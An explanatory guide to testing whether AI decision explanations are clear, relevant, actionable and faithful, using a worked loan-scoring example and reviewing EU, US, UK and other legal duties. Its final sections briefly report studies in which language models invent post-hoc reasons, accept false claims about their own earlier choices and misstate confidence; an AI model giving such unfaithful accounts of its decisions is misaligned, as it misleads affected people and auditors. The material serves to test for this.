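# Testing whether AI decisions come with clear, relevant and actionable explanations

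## What the test checks

Organisations use AI systems to decide, or to help people decide, who gets a loan, which job applicants a recruiter sees first and which patients need a doctor soonest. Many of these systems also produce an explanation, which is a statement of the reasons and factors behind a decision, given with it or afterwards. For example, "You pay too much on existing debts for your income" explains a refused loan. Lenders send these explanations to applicants, hospital software shows them to doctors, and auditors read them when checking whether a system works as its owner claims.

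Tests of explanations check whether the people who receive an explanation understand it, whether it is specific to the decision, whether the factors it cites contributed to the outcome, and whether anyone can act on it. They do not measure how often the system decides correctly, for which there are separate, long-established measures.

### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender scores loan applications by a simple rule. Every applicant starts with 100 points. The system subtracts one point for each percent of monthly income that goes to debts, 10 points for each missed payment in the past year, and 15 points if the applicant has been in her job for less than twelve months. An applicant needs at least 36 points to be approved. The form also asks what the loan is for, but the answer doesn't affect the score.

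One applicant earns €2,400 a month and pays €1,080 of it on debts, which is 45%. She missed two payments in the past year and has been seven months in her job. Her score is

100 − 45 − (2 × 10) − 15 = 20

so she falls 16 points short and the lender refuses the loan.

Few real credit models are this easy to read. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, calls a model "self-interpretable" if a person can read it directly and follow it from input to output. Other systems need a post-hoc explanation, which usually comes from a second piece of software. The lender's rule is a good practice case because it is self-interpretable, so anyone can work out what drove the refusal and check a proposed explanation against it. With a large neural network, the tester can't read the reasons directly and has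 to infer them from experiments.

The example also shows why Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. Suppose the lender's file is out of date and the applicant really pays €600 a month on debts. Her true share is 25%, her true score is 40, and the refusal was a mistake. An explanation that cites the €1,080 figure still accurately describes how the system reached the refusal. It is also the most useful thing the lender could send her, because she can spot the wrong number and contest it. A system can also give an invented reason for a correct refusal, which a test of decision accuracy would not catch.

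The test covers only outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind one particular result in everyday language. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes these from process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good governance when it designed and used a system. A lender might publish an honest account of how it built and monitors its scoring system, and an applicant would still not know why it turned her down.

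### Where explanations come from

A self-explanation is an explanation that a language model writes about its own output. If a language model had read the applicant's file, refused the loan and added "her debt payments are high for her income", that sentence would be a self-explanation. Self-explanations are easy to produce and anyone can read them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be cautious about them. The model generates them the same way it generates its answers, without access to a record of how it reached the decision. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision, so the tester may get an explanation of a slightly different decision.

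A feature attribution comes from a separate method that assigns each input a share of the result. LIME, a widely used method, varies the inputs around a single case, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to those changes. SHAP, another method, divides the difference between this result and an average result among the inputs. For the refused applicant, an attribution might read: debts −45, missed payments −20, time in job −15, loan purpose 0. Those figures compare her with someone who has no debts, no missed payments and a long-held job. SHAP would instead compare her with an average applicant, and if that applicant's debts take 30% of income, the share for debts shrinks to −15. Both figures for debts are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the point of comparison can easily misread either.

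A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. An example is "Had you missed no payments in the past year, we would have approved the loan", which is true because the score would have been 40. Phillips and colleagues quote a stricter definition from another work, in which the explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that produces the other outcome. Cutting her debt payments to €696 a month, or 29% of income, would also have brought approval, with exactly 36 points. Whether that is a smaller change than having two fewer missed payments depends on how one measures. Companies that want to keep their models secret like counterfactuals because they can give one without revealing the scoring rule.

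Some systems combine these types. For example, a lender could let the scoring rule decide, compute an attribution and then have a language model turn the numbers into a letter. Herrewijnen and colleagues see promise in this for readers without technical training, but they warn that the language model can omit causes, read too much into them or make them up. The explanation can therefore be false even when the rule is fully transparent.

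### Four letters about one refusal

Here are four explanations the lender might send the applicant, who wrote on the form that she wanted the money for a holiday.

- An empty one: "You did not meet our criteria."
- A technical one: "Adverse outcome. S = 100 − 100·DTI − 10·DLQ12 − 15·I(TEN<12) = 20; threshold 36. DTI 0.45, DLQ12 2, TEN 7."
- A fluent one: "Thank you for applying. We looked closely at your request for a holiday loan. Borrowing for travel carries more risk than borrowing for something lasting, such as home repairs, and for that reason we cannot approve it. You are welcome to apply again for a different purpose."
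- A good one: "Applications start at 100 points and need 36 for approval. Yours ended at 20. Your debt payments (€1,080 a month, 45% of your income) took off 45 points, two missed payments in the past year took off 20, and less than twelve months in your job took off 15. With debt payments of €696 a month or less, and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan. If any of these figures is wrong, send us proof and a member of staff will look at the decision again."

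An explanation is *clear* when its intended reader understands it correctly, as shown by the questions they can answer about it afterwards. The empty letter uses no difficult words, but after reading it the applicant can't say which of her circumstances counted. She can't say after reading the technical letter either, though an auditor who knows the abbreviations could use it to recompute the score in half a minute. Clarity therefore depends on the reader. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and friends with no training.

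An explanation is *relevant* when it is specific to the decision it explains and the factors it cites actually influenced that decision. A cited factor is an input that the explanation names as having influenced the decision. The empty letter fails because it cites no factors and could go to every applicant the lender has turned down. The fluent letter is specific to the applicant, even mentioning the holiday, but it fails because the one factor it cites had a weight of zero.

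*Actionable* means that the explanation enables its reader to take a suitable step. An applicant might correct her data, appeal or change her circumstances, while a loan officer might override the system. For the person affected by the decision, the most important steps are those that could get her a different decision, which are called recourse. The fluent letter doesn't offer recourse, although it seems to, because if she applied again for home repairs, she would still score 20. The definition needs the word "suitable" because a false explanation can also lead people to act.

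An explanation is *plausible* when it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is true of the system. It is *faithful* when it agrees with what produced the decision, as far as tests can show. Nobody can read the real causes directly off a large model, so testers look for them by changing inputs. A necessity score is how often the decision changes when one factor changes and the rest stay the same. A sufficiency score is how often the decision stays the same when the tester keeps one factor and removes the other changeable inputs. Loan purpose would get a necessity score of zero, because no answer in that box alters the outcome.

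Relevance and faithfulness overlap, but an explanation can be relevant without being faithful. Suppose the lender had written only, "We refused because you have been in your job for just seven months." That reason is specific to her and did lower her score by 15 points, so it passes as relevant. But it is a badly incomplete account of the refusal. With twelve months in the job and nothing else changed, she would have scored 35, and the lender would still have refused her for being one point short. An applicant who trusted this letter might wait five months and then be refused again.

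With the applicant as the reader, the four letters come out roughly as follows.

| Letter | Clear | Relevant | Actionable | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | No | No | Possibly | Cites no factor to check |
| Technical | No | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Fluent | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for "relevant" and "faithful" follow from the scoring rule. Those for "clear" and "plausible" are predictions about how a person would respond, which only real readers could confirm. The technical letter is marked "possibly" because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a layperson may find technical vocabulary convincing where an expert would notice the flawed reasoning behind it. Ratings of plausibility therefore mean little unless we know who gave them.

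A tester who relied on readers' impressions would give the fluent letter high marks because it is polite, gives a reason that a bank might plausibly have, and ends with a suggestion. Only someone who knows the rule could spot its one serious defect.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still be useful?

In an opinion piece with no experiments of its own, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations can be "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". This seems to conflict with their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also say that actionability complements faithfulness and cannot replace it.

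One proposal is to treat a self-explanation as an argument for a human decision-maker to weigh, rather than as a report on what happened inside the model. This seems right for a doctor. If a model suggests a diagnosis and lists the clinical evidence for it, the doctor can check that evidence against the patient, and whether the model actually relied on it is secondary. But a loan applicant wants to know what the lender's system did with her file, and she has nothing to check the answer against. Even an excellent argument for refusing holiday loans in general would be of no use to her. So for people who are subject to a decision, the first requirement is that the explanation be faithful to how the system reached it. The case for relaxing that requirement applies at most to people who make the decision and can examine the evidence themselves.

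### The OWASP test and NIST's four principles

Guidance for testers has begun to include separate tests for explanations. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation best known for free guidance on software security, released version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025. The guide groups its tests into four layers (application, model, infrastructure and data). It starts from the premise that AI systems fail in ways that security testing alone doesn't cover, and it lists "non-transparent or unexplainable outputs" among those failures. The corresponding test, "Testing for Explainability and Interpretability" (AITG-APP-14), is the last of fourteen application tests in OWASP's repository. Hallucinations (AITG-APP-11) and over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong (AITG-APP-13), have their own tests.

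A third-party summary by mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, breaks AITG-APP-14 into five steps. The tester asks the system to explain its decisions, judges the quality and faithfulness of the explanations, compares them with the model's actual behaviour, considers whether people without technical training can follow them, and checks that an audit trail of the decisions exists. The summary is a paraphrase to use with some care, since it counts 44 tests in the guide while the repository lists 32. The outline is sensible but very general. It sets no pass mark, and a tester assessing the four loan letters would still have to work out how to compare an explanation with the model's behaviour and how many readers to ask.

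NIST's principles are older and more careful about definitions. Phillips and colleagues propose four for any system that is supposed to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand what it supplies.
- Explanation Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
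- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The Explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so even the empty letter might satisfy it. The fluent letter satisfies both Explanation and Meaningful. Only Explanation Accuracy rules it out, and Phillips and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers were still developing ways to measure that principle. They also allow brief explanations, which may omit detail that a specialist would want. A detailed explanation can be accurate but useless to most of its readers, as the technical letter is.

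Knowledge Limits doesn't correspond to clear, relevant or actionable, but it affects what an explanation should contain. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird. The lender's rule has a similar gap because an applicant with no income has no debt percentage. The output should tell her that the rule can't score her case and that a person will look at it.

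Other bodies also distinguish between whether an explanation is understood and whether it is true. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, scores faithfulness and comprehensibility separately in its AI Explainability Scorecard. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) start with stakeholders in their specification TS 6254, and describe methods for meeting the explainability objectives of groups from policy makers to end users.

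Actionability gets much less attention in these documents. It is not one of NIST's principles, though Phillips and colleagues come close to it when they discuss the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the reasons for the warning so that a wide audience can understand it and move quickly. Mastepanoski's five steps don't include it. The Cloud Security Alliance treats it as part of comprehensibility and asks whether the explanation helps a non-technical expert "understand and act". But a person can understand an explanation without knowing how to act on it. If the good letter left out its last two sentences, about €696 and sending proof, the applicant would still understand exactly why the lender refused her, but she would not know what level of debt would have been low enough, or that anyone at the lender was willing to look again.

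## Setting the requirements: readers and legal duties

A requirement such as "the system must explain its decisions" is too vague to test, because each of the lender's four letters explains something to somebody and so would pass. Before collecting any explanations, the tester has to write down who will read them, what those readers must be able to work out, and what would count as failure. Some of these criteria come from the organisation's own needs and others from the law.

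### Four readers and their questions

An explanation of a single decision can have four kinds of reader. The affected person is the one whose loan, job or treatment depends on the decision. The operator, such as a loan officer or a doctor, uses the system's output at work and may be able to overrule it. Developers build and repair the system, and auditors check it for its owner, a regulator or a court.

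| Reader | Question the reader must be able to answer | What that means for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why did I get this result, are the facts right, and what can I do about it? | The applicant can name the three factors that lowered her score, spot a wrong figure and say where to send proof |
| Operator | Should I follow this output or overrule it? | The loan officer sees that the result hangs on the €1,080 figure and can compare it with the bank statements |
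| Developer | Did the system use the inputs we intended, in the way we intended? | The developer can confirm that loan purpose took off no points |
| Auditor | Can I reproduce this decision, and do the stated reasons match it? | The auditor recomputes the score of 20 and finds the same factors in the letter |

One text rarely serves all four readers. The technical letter, for example, suits an auditor but not the applicant. A lender can reasonably produce a letter, a screen for the loan officer and a log entry, as long as all three describe the same decision. This consistency is also a test criterion, so a letter fails if it cites a factor that has zero points in the log.

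Testers can turn the same question into different criteria. For example, "the letter gives the reasons for the refusal" could mean that the letter must cite every factor that would have changed the result on its own. The applicant's debts and missed payments each meet that condition, but her time in her job doesn't, so the letter may leave it out. A stricter version requires the letter to cite every factor that lowered her score, which includes all three. A letter that cites only debts and missed payments would pass the first version but fail the second. Where the law doesn't specify a version, testers should choose one before they see any letters, because afterwards they could easily find a reading that passes a letter they favour.

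### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person bring in a human, state her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and for years lawyers disputed whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to have a particular decision explained.

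The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court that referred the case noticed that this could hardly be the assessment that had led to the refusal.

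The judges held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. They tied this to Article 22, because people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. They also held that the explanation must meet Article 12(1), which requires concise, intelligible and easily accessible information in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet that standard, but the system's complexity doesn't excuse sending nothing.

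The lender's letters do about as well here as they did against the definitions of clear and relevant. The words "actually applied" are enough to rule out the fluent letter, and they are the closest the judgment comes to a legal requirement of faithfulness. In CK's own case, the Court held that if the real profiling produced a different result from the one the firm sent her, the firm has to explain how it obtained the real one.

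For profiling of this kind, the Court of Justice of the European Union added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. The good letter's counterfactual about €696 does this. Because the Court wrote "could", a tester shouldn't automatically pass every counterfactual.

The judgment gives affected people less help with checking whether an explanation is true. An expert in the Vienna proceedings had proposed giving CK at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could verify these, the expert also proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice did not adopt this proposal. It confirmed her right, under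 another part of Article 15, to check that her personal data are correct, but it did not require an explanation detailed enough for her to audit the scoring herself. Someone with access to the system therefore has to audit it, whether the organisation's own tester, a regulator or a court.

Trade secrets don't remove the duty to explain a decision. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court found that a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would expose a business secret, is incompatible with the GDPR. A letter should fail the test if its only explanation is that the scoring method is confidential.

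### The Dutch regulator's draft

The judgment leaves open what a compliant letter looks like. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave a much more detailed answer in its 31-page draft guidance on the right to an explanation, which was open for consultation from 21 April to 26 May 2026. According to CPDP's workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the guidance was due to be published later that year. The draft is not binding, but it shows companies with Dutch customers how the regulator is likely to interpret the law.

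On request, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the authority expects an explanation of the individual decision with the following contents:

- the personal data that served as factors in the decision
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in this case, the steps taken and any intermediate scores
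- the relationship between the data and the outcome.

The explanation should therefore include time in the job as a third factor if it counted in the decision, even though it could not have changed the result alone.

The authority recommends presenting all this in layers. The person first sees a short overview with the decision, its consequences, her rights and the most relevant data, and can then open the details. Even the good letter falls short of that overview, because it doesn't tell the applicant that a machine made the decision, and it offers a review by a member of staff only "if any of these figures is wrong". Article 22(3) sets no such condition. An applicant whose figures are all correct may still want a person to consider that she missed two payments while in hospital. Because the letter explains the score very well, a tester who looked only at the factors would miss that it gets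 her rights slightly wrong.

Some of the authority's advice can be used as test criteria almost as written. Citing an Amsterdam court ruling, it tells organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", so a word search can flag explanations that might fail. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a trade-press report, describes the draft's example of bad wording, in which a lender tells an applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the authority's preferred version, the lender tells her that it rejected the application and that the amount requested mattered most. This wording is clearly better, but one factor without its weight or threshold would not by itself supply the contents that the authority lists elsewhere.

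The draft also recounts a Finnish case in which a man asked why an automated system had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could not reasonably change his sex or mother tongue, but this explanation was among the most useful the lender could have given him, because it gave him grounds to challenge the decision as discriminatory. A criterion that admits only changeable factors would have excluded it.

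### Article 86 and its uncertain date

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave a gap when a person makes the final decision with a machine's advice. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, partly fills it. Affected people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations. Agent Liability EU's compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the duty also covers decisions with a human in the loop. If a loan officer signs a refusal after seeing a score of 20, the lender must therefore explain what the score contributed as well as why the officer refused.

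Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring and recruitment, and this restriction makes its starting date hard to determine. On 24 July 2026 the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the AI Omnibus. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the timetable does not postpone. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that duties the Omnibus doesn't specifically address keep their dates.

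On that reading, the right to an explanation already applies. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any system. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose which sections to postpone and didn't include the one containing Article 86. The amended timetable doesn't resolve the disagreement. A cautious test plan would treat the duty as current. This adds little work where the GDPR already requires an explanation, and it matters most for decisions that staff sign.

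The GDPR's safeguards may change too, because a separate omnibus proposal would alter its rules on automated decisions. According to a report from the Dutch parliament, Staten-Generaal (2026), experts objected in May that this and several other proposed changes went beyond the technical adjustments that omnibus laws are meant for. Because the rules may change, each criterion should include the date of the legal text it is based on.

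### American rules on reasons

The most specific duty to explain a decision in the United States comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and long predates language models. It requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score is insufficient.

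Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender must give the actual reasons, drawn from factors that the scoring system scored. The fluent letter fails here as it does in the EU. The American standard is otherwise much lighter. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is acceptable without any mention of seven months or twelve. A notice that listed only "debt payments, missed payments, length of employment" could therefore pass Regulation B without telling her what level of debt to aim for. Compliance with this rule is evidence that an explanation is relevant, but little evidence that it is actionable.

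The commentary also allows lenders to choose among methods for ranking the factors, including comparison with an average applicant. The choice can change the order. Our applicant loses the most points for debts when compared with someone who has none. When compared with the average applicant in the earlier SHAP example, and assuming that person missed no payments, our applicant loses more for missed payments (20 points) than for debts (15). A tester who uses a different comparison from the lender's could therefore fail a lawful notice.

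The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, has applied it to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 rejects the defence that a model is too complex for the lender to identify its reasons. Circular 2023-03 warns lenders against picking the nearest item from the bureau's sample checklist when it doesn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a test plan should rely on either circular only after checking that it still stands. The circulars only interpret the regulation, so the requirement to give specific and actual reasons, which comes from the regulation and its commentary, would still apply if both were withdrawn.

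States are adding duties to explain decisions beyond credit. Under California's privacy regulations, businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or lending, must comply by 1 January 2027. If a consumer asks, the business must explain how the technology processed her information to produce its output about her, and how the business used that output. Colorado's SB 26-189 and Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 are newer. An organisation with applicants in either state should write its criteria from that state's statute, since meeting California's rules does not show that it meets another state's.

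Under US federal law, software that gives recommendations to clinicians can stay outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, it enables them to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. The explanation is for the operator, in this case the clinician. If it fails, the manufacturer may have to meet the rules for medical devices, but the patient gains no right to be told anything. A doctor with two minutes and a list of 40 weighted inputs has in some sense received a basis for the recommendation, but she probably couldn't review it. A useful criterion would therefore take into account the time and information that clinicians have.

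### Explaining a decision or describing a system

The Dutch authority distinguishes a general explanation of a system, which several laws require organisations to give everyone, from a specific explanation of one decision. The two are easily confused. The general explanation, typically in a privacy statement, tells people before any decision which categories of data the system may use and how much the factors weigh overall. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to provide it unprompted. Organisations give a specific explanation when a person requests one, normally within a month, though PPC Land reports that complex cases may take two months more.

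Australia's new duty is general. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make significant decisions, and what kinds of decisions those are. A lender could comply with one page for all applicants, without explaining individual refusals. California requires both a general notice before use and an answer to the individual afterwards.

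Privacy policies and refusal letters need different tests. A privacy policy can be the same for everyone, but identical text in a thousand refusal letters strongly suggests that none of them explains a decision. The tester should also keep the results separate. A lender with an excellent privacy policy and a refusal letter that explains nothing has met one duty and failed another, and averaging the two results would hide the failure.

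The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute, covers both readers' needs and legal duties. It distinguishes outcome-based from process-based explanations and sorts explanations into six types: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A refused applicant should get at least the rationale (why the system reached this result) and responsibility (whom to contact for a human review). The guidance is a good source of questions to ask, but it is not a binding code, so failing to meet it is not in itself a breach of the law. It also predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions.

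### How much explanation is enough?

The lender's rule is easy to explain, but it is unclear whether an organisation that uses a large language model for such decisions can meet these duties at all.

The Dutch authority finds that no method yet explains opaque models well enough for automated decisions. It calls a model opaque when no current technique can recover the relationship between its inputs and outputs. For less opaque systems, it cites research that found no technique, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, complete enough on its own. It also rejects self-explanations. A language model asked for the square root of 9 can answer "3" and add that 3 times 3 is 9, which correctly justifies the answer but contains no information about how the system produced it. An organisation must therefore establish before deployment whether it will be able to explain its decisions. Together with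 the Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse, this implies that some systems may not lawfully make such decisions alone.

The opposing argument is that demanding fuller explanations from a machine than from a person is a double standard. A loan officer who refuses an application can't report what happened in her brain, and psychologists have long known that people give sincere but wrong accounts of their own choices. The law requires her to give reasons that the applicant can understand and dispute, and has never required a complete causal history. By the same argument, demanding more from a machine could push lenders back to human judgement that is no easier to inspect.

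The judgment gives this argument some support. The Court of Justice of the European Union asked for concise information, did not require disclosure of the full algorithm and allowed that a counterfactual might suffice. A lender can compute a counterfactual without inspecting the model's internals, by submitting the same file with lower debts and seeing whether the answer changes. So a language model's opacity doesn't rule out every lawful explanation.

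This argument has two weaknesses. First, the Court asked for the procedure "actually applied", so a reason that sounds like a good loan officer's isn't enough if the system used something else. The comparison with humans justifies a modest level of detail, but not a false reason. Second, a single counterfactual establishes less for an opaque model than for a simple rule. The good letter can promise approval at "€696 a month or less" because lower debts always raise the score. A language model might approve the file at €696 and refuse it at €600, or answer differently when asked twice. The lender would have to test many values, several times each, before making the same promise.

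The Dutch position seems right about unchecked self-explanations, but too pessimistic if it means that no tested statement about an opaque system could satisfy the Court. Still, a lender has no truthful explanation to send if it can't find a stable counterfactual or can't show that the factors in its letters affect the result. That lender should not let its system decide alone, even if the letters are well written.

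### From duties to questions

The tester answers each question below about a single explanation or, for Australia, a single privacy policy, and a "no" is a failure. The questions are working criteria and don't replace legal advice on whether a duty covers a particular system.

| Duty | Status in October 2026 | Pass or fail question |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), form | In force | Can the affected person tell from the explanation which of her data the system used and how they led to the result? |
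| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), truth | In force | Does the explanation describe the procedure that the system actually applied to her? |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | In force; changes proposed | Can she obtain human review, state her view and contest the decision without first proving an error? |
| Dutch authority's draft | Consultation closed in May; not binding | Does the answer to her request give the data, the weights, the intermediate steps and their link to the outcome, without "may", "could" or "possibly"? |
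| AI Act Article 86 | General date 2 August 2026; high-risk classification postponed to 2 December 2027 | Does the explanation state what the AI system contributed and the main elements of the decision, even where a person signed it? |
| US Regulation B | In force | Does the notice give the principal reasons actually used, beyond "internal standards" or a low score? |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Compliance date 1 January 2027 | Does a consumer who asks learn how the system processed her data and how the business used the output? |
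| FDA guidance on clinical software | Current guidance; a condition for staying outside device rules | Can the intended clinician review the basis of this recommendation without relying primarily on the software? |
| UK regulator's guidance | Not binding; predates the 2025 Act | Does the explanation give the reasons for this result in plain language and say whom to contact for a review? |
| Australia's privacy policy duty | Starts 10 December 2026; general description only | Does the policy state the kinds of personal information used and the kinds of decisions made? |

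## Choosing decisions to test and asking for explanations

Once the criteria are written down, the tester needs decisions to apply them to. The lender's recent refusals are the easiest to collect, but most are clear cases, which make poor explanations look good.

Suppose an applicant pays 60% of her income on debts, missed five payments and is new in her job. Her score is 100 − 60 − 50 − 15 = −25. A refusal letter could correctly give either her debts or her missed payments as the reason, so a lender could send "your debts are too high" to every such applicant and rarely be wrong. Changing one input at a time doesn't help either. With no debts she would score 35, still one point short of approval, so debts, the biggest cause of the refusal, get a necessity score of zero, the same as loan purpose, which the system never used.

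Exam designers face the same problem. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, put 60 graduate economics problems to 38 language models and observed that a set of problems discriminates poorly if every model solves it or none does. Explanations also need a range of difficulty. One workable split of 100 loan decisions is:

| Group | Cases | Loan example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
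| Borderline | 35 | Scores from 31 to 40 | Reasons that don't account for the result |
| Clear refusals | 15 | Scores below 10 | Standard text sent to everyone |
| Clear approvals | 15 | Scores above 60 | Approvals credited to factors that had no weight |
| Known errors | 15 | The file with €1,080 of debt payments instead of €600 | Letters that hide the wrong figure |
| Rare groups | 20 | Applicants with no income or with income from abroad | Explanations that fit only typical applicants |

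The tester should draw cases at random within each group, before reading any letters. If a language model decides without giving a score, the tester can find borderline cases by running each file several times and picking the files whose results vary between runs.

Rare groups need their own places in the sample because their failures barely affect the overall failure rate. If a random sample of 100 includes five applicants with no income and all five of their letters fail, they add only five percentage points to that rate.

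The sample should also contain pairs of files that differ in one input. With debt payments of €720 a month, our applicant would score 35, and with €696 she would score 36. If the refusal letter for the first file doesn't mention debts, it leaves out the only difference between a refusal and an approval. In another pair, the loan purpose changes from a holiday to home repairs, and neither the result nor the stated reasons should change.

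### Questions for the refused loan

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that people ask about AI systems, including "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that". They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what their products' users wanted to know. Of the 170 questions the designers recalled, 124 fitted the bank's categories. This evidence is second-hand, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study users' needs directly. The bank is still a better starting point than a tester's own guesses, and the table draws on it for the refused loan.

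| Question | Wording | Correct answer under the lender's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Why this result? | "Why did you refuse this application?" | It scored 20 and needed 36; debts took off 45 points, missed payments 20 and time in job 15 |
| Why not the other? | "What kept this application from being approved?" | A 16-point gap, which having no debts or no missed payments would have closed |
| What mattered most? | "Compared with an applicant who has no debts, no missed payments and a long-held job, which item cost the most points?" | Debts |
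| What would change it? | "Which change to a single item would have led to approval?" | Debt payments of €696 or less, or no missed payments |
| What was ignored? | "Which items on the form had no effect on the result?" | Loan purpose |
| How sure is the system? | "How close was this decision, and would the same file get the same result again?" | 16 points short; yes, always |

If the system produces only a fixed letter, the tester checks whether the letter answers the same questions.

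A language model's answers to the last two questions need particular care. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each economics problem, which lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems as easier. So a model's answer may state that the holiday was ignored when it wasn't, and the stated confidence may also be wrong. The tester can check the first by changing the loan purpose, and the second by running the file several times. If the answer states certainty but the model refuses the file in only six of ten runs, the answer fails.

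The wording of a request for an explanation must not suggest an answer. If asked "Why did her job history lead you to refuse?", a model could give job history as its reason only because the question mentioned it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 language models choose between two texts, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one and asked why. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false premise in 4% to 33% of trials. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak, which is another reason to include borderline cases.

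Open questions let the system name any factor, but they make answers harder to compare. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared 13 prompt formats and chose the one with the most repeatable answers, which makes the model pick from a fixed list of factors. But the model can't report a factor missing from the list, such as the applicant's surname. A tester can ask the open question first and use the list in a separate run.

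### Volunteered, requested together or requested afterwards

Some systems explain their decisions without being asked. Akimitsu's models explained 58% of their answers without a request and 93% when asked. The irrelevant passage reduced the share explained without a request from 61% to 55%, so a tester who collects only unrequested explanations gets fewer from the cases where models do worse. If the law or the lender's own policy requires an explanation, a missing one counts as a failure.

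When the tester asks for a decision and an explanation in the same reply, their order matters because a language model generates text in sequence, and each part can depend on what came before. The explanation can influence the decision only if it comes first, and even then it may not.

The request for an explanation can also come after the decision, in a separate message. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) first asks the model for only an answer, then asks it to explain why it gave that answer and to mention only what was relevant. This keeps the request from influencing the decision, but the model may simply construct a case for the answer it can see. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), explanations requested after a choice matched whatever the model had chosen. When the researchers had already put a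 secret choice and a reason for it into the conversation, the models recovered that reason. A later request can therefore retrieve a reason that is already in the conversation, but if there isn't one, the model may be producing a new reason.

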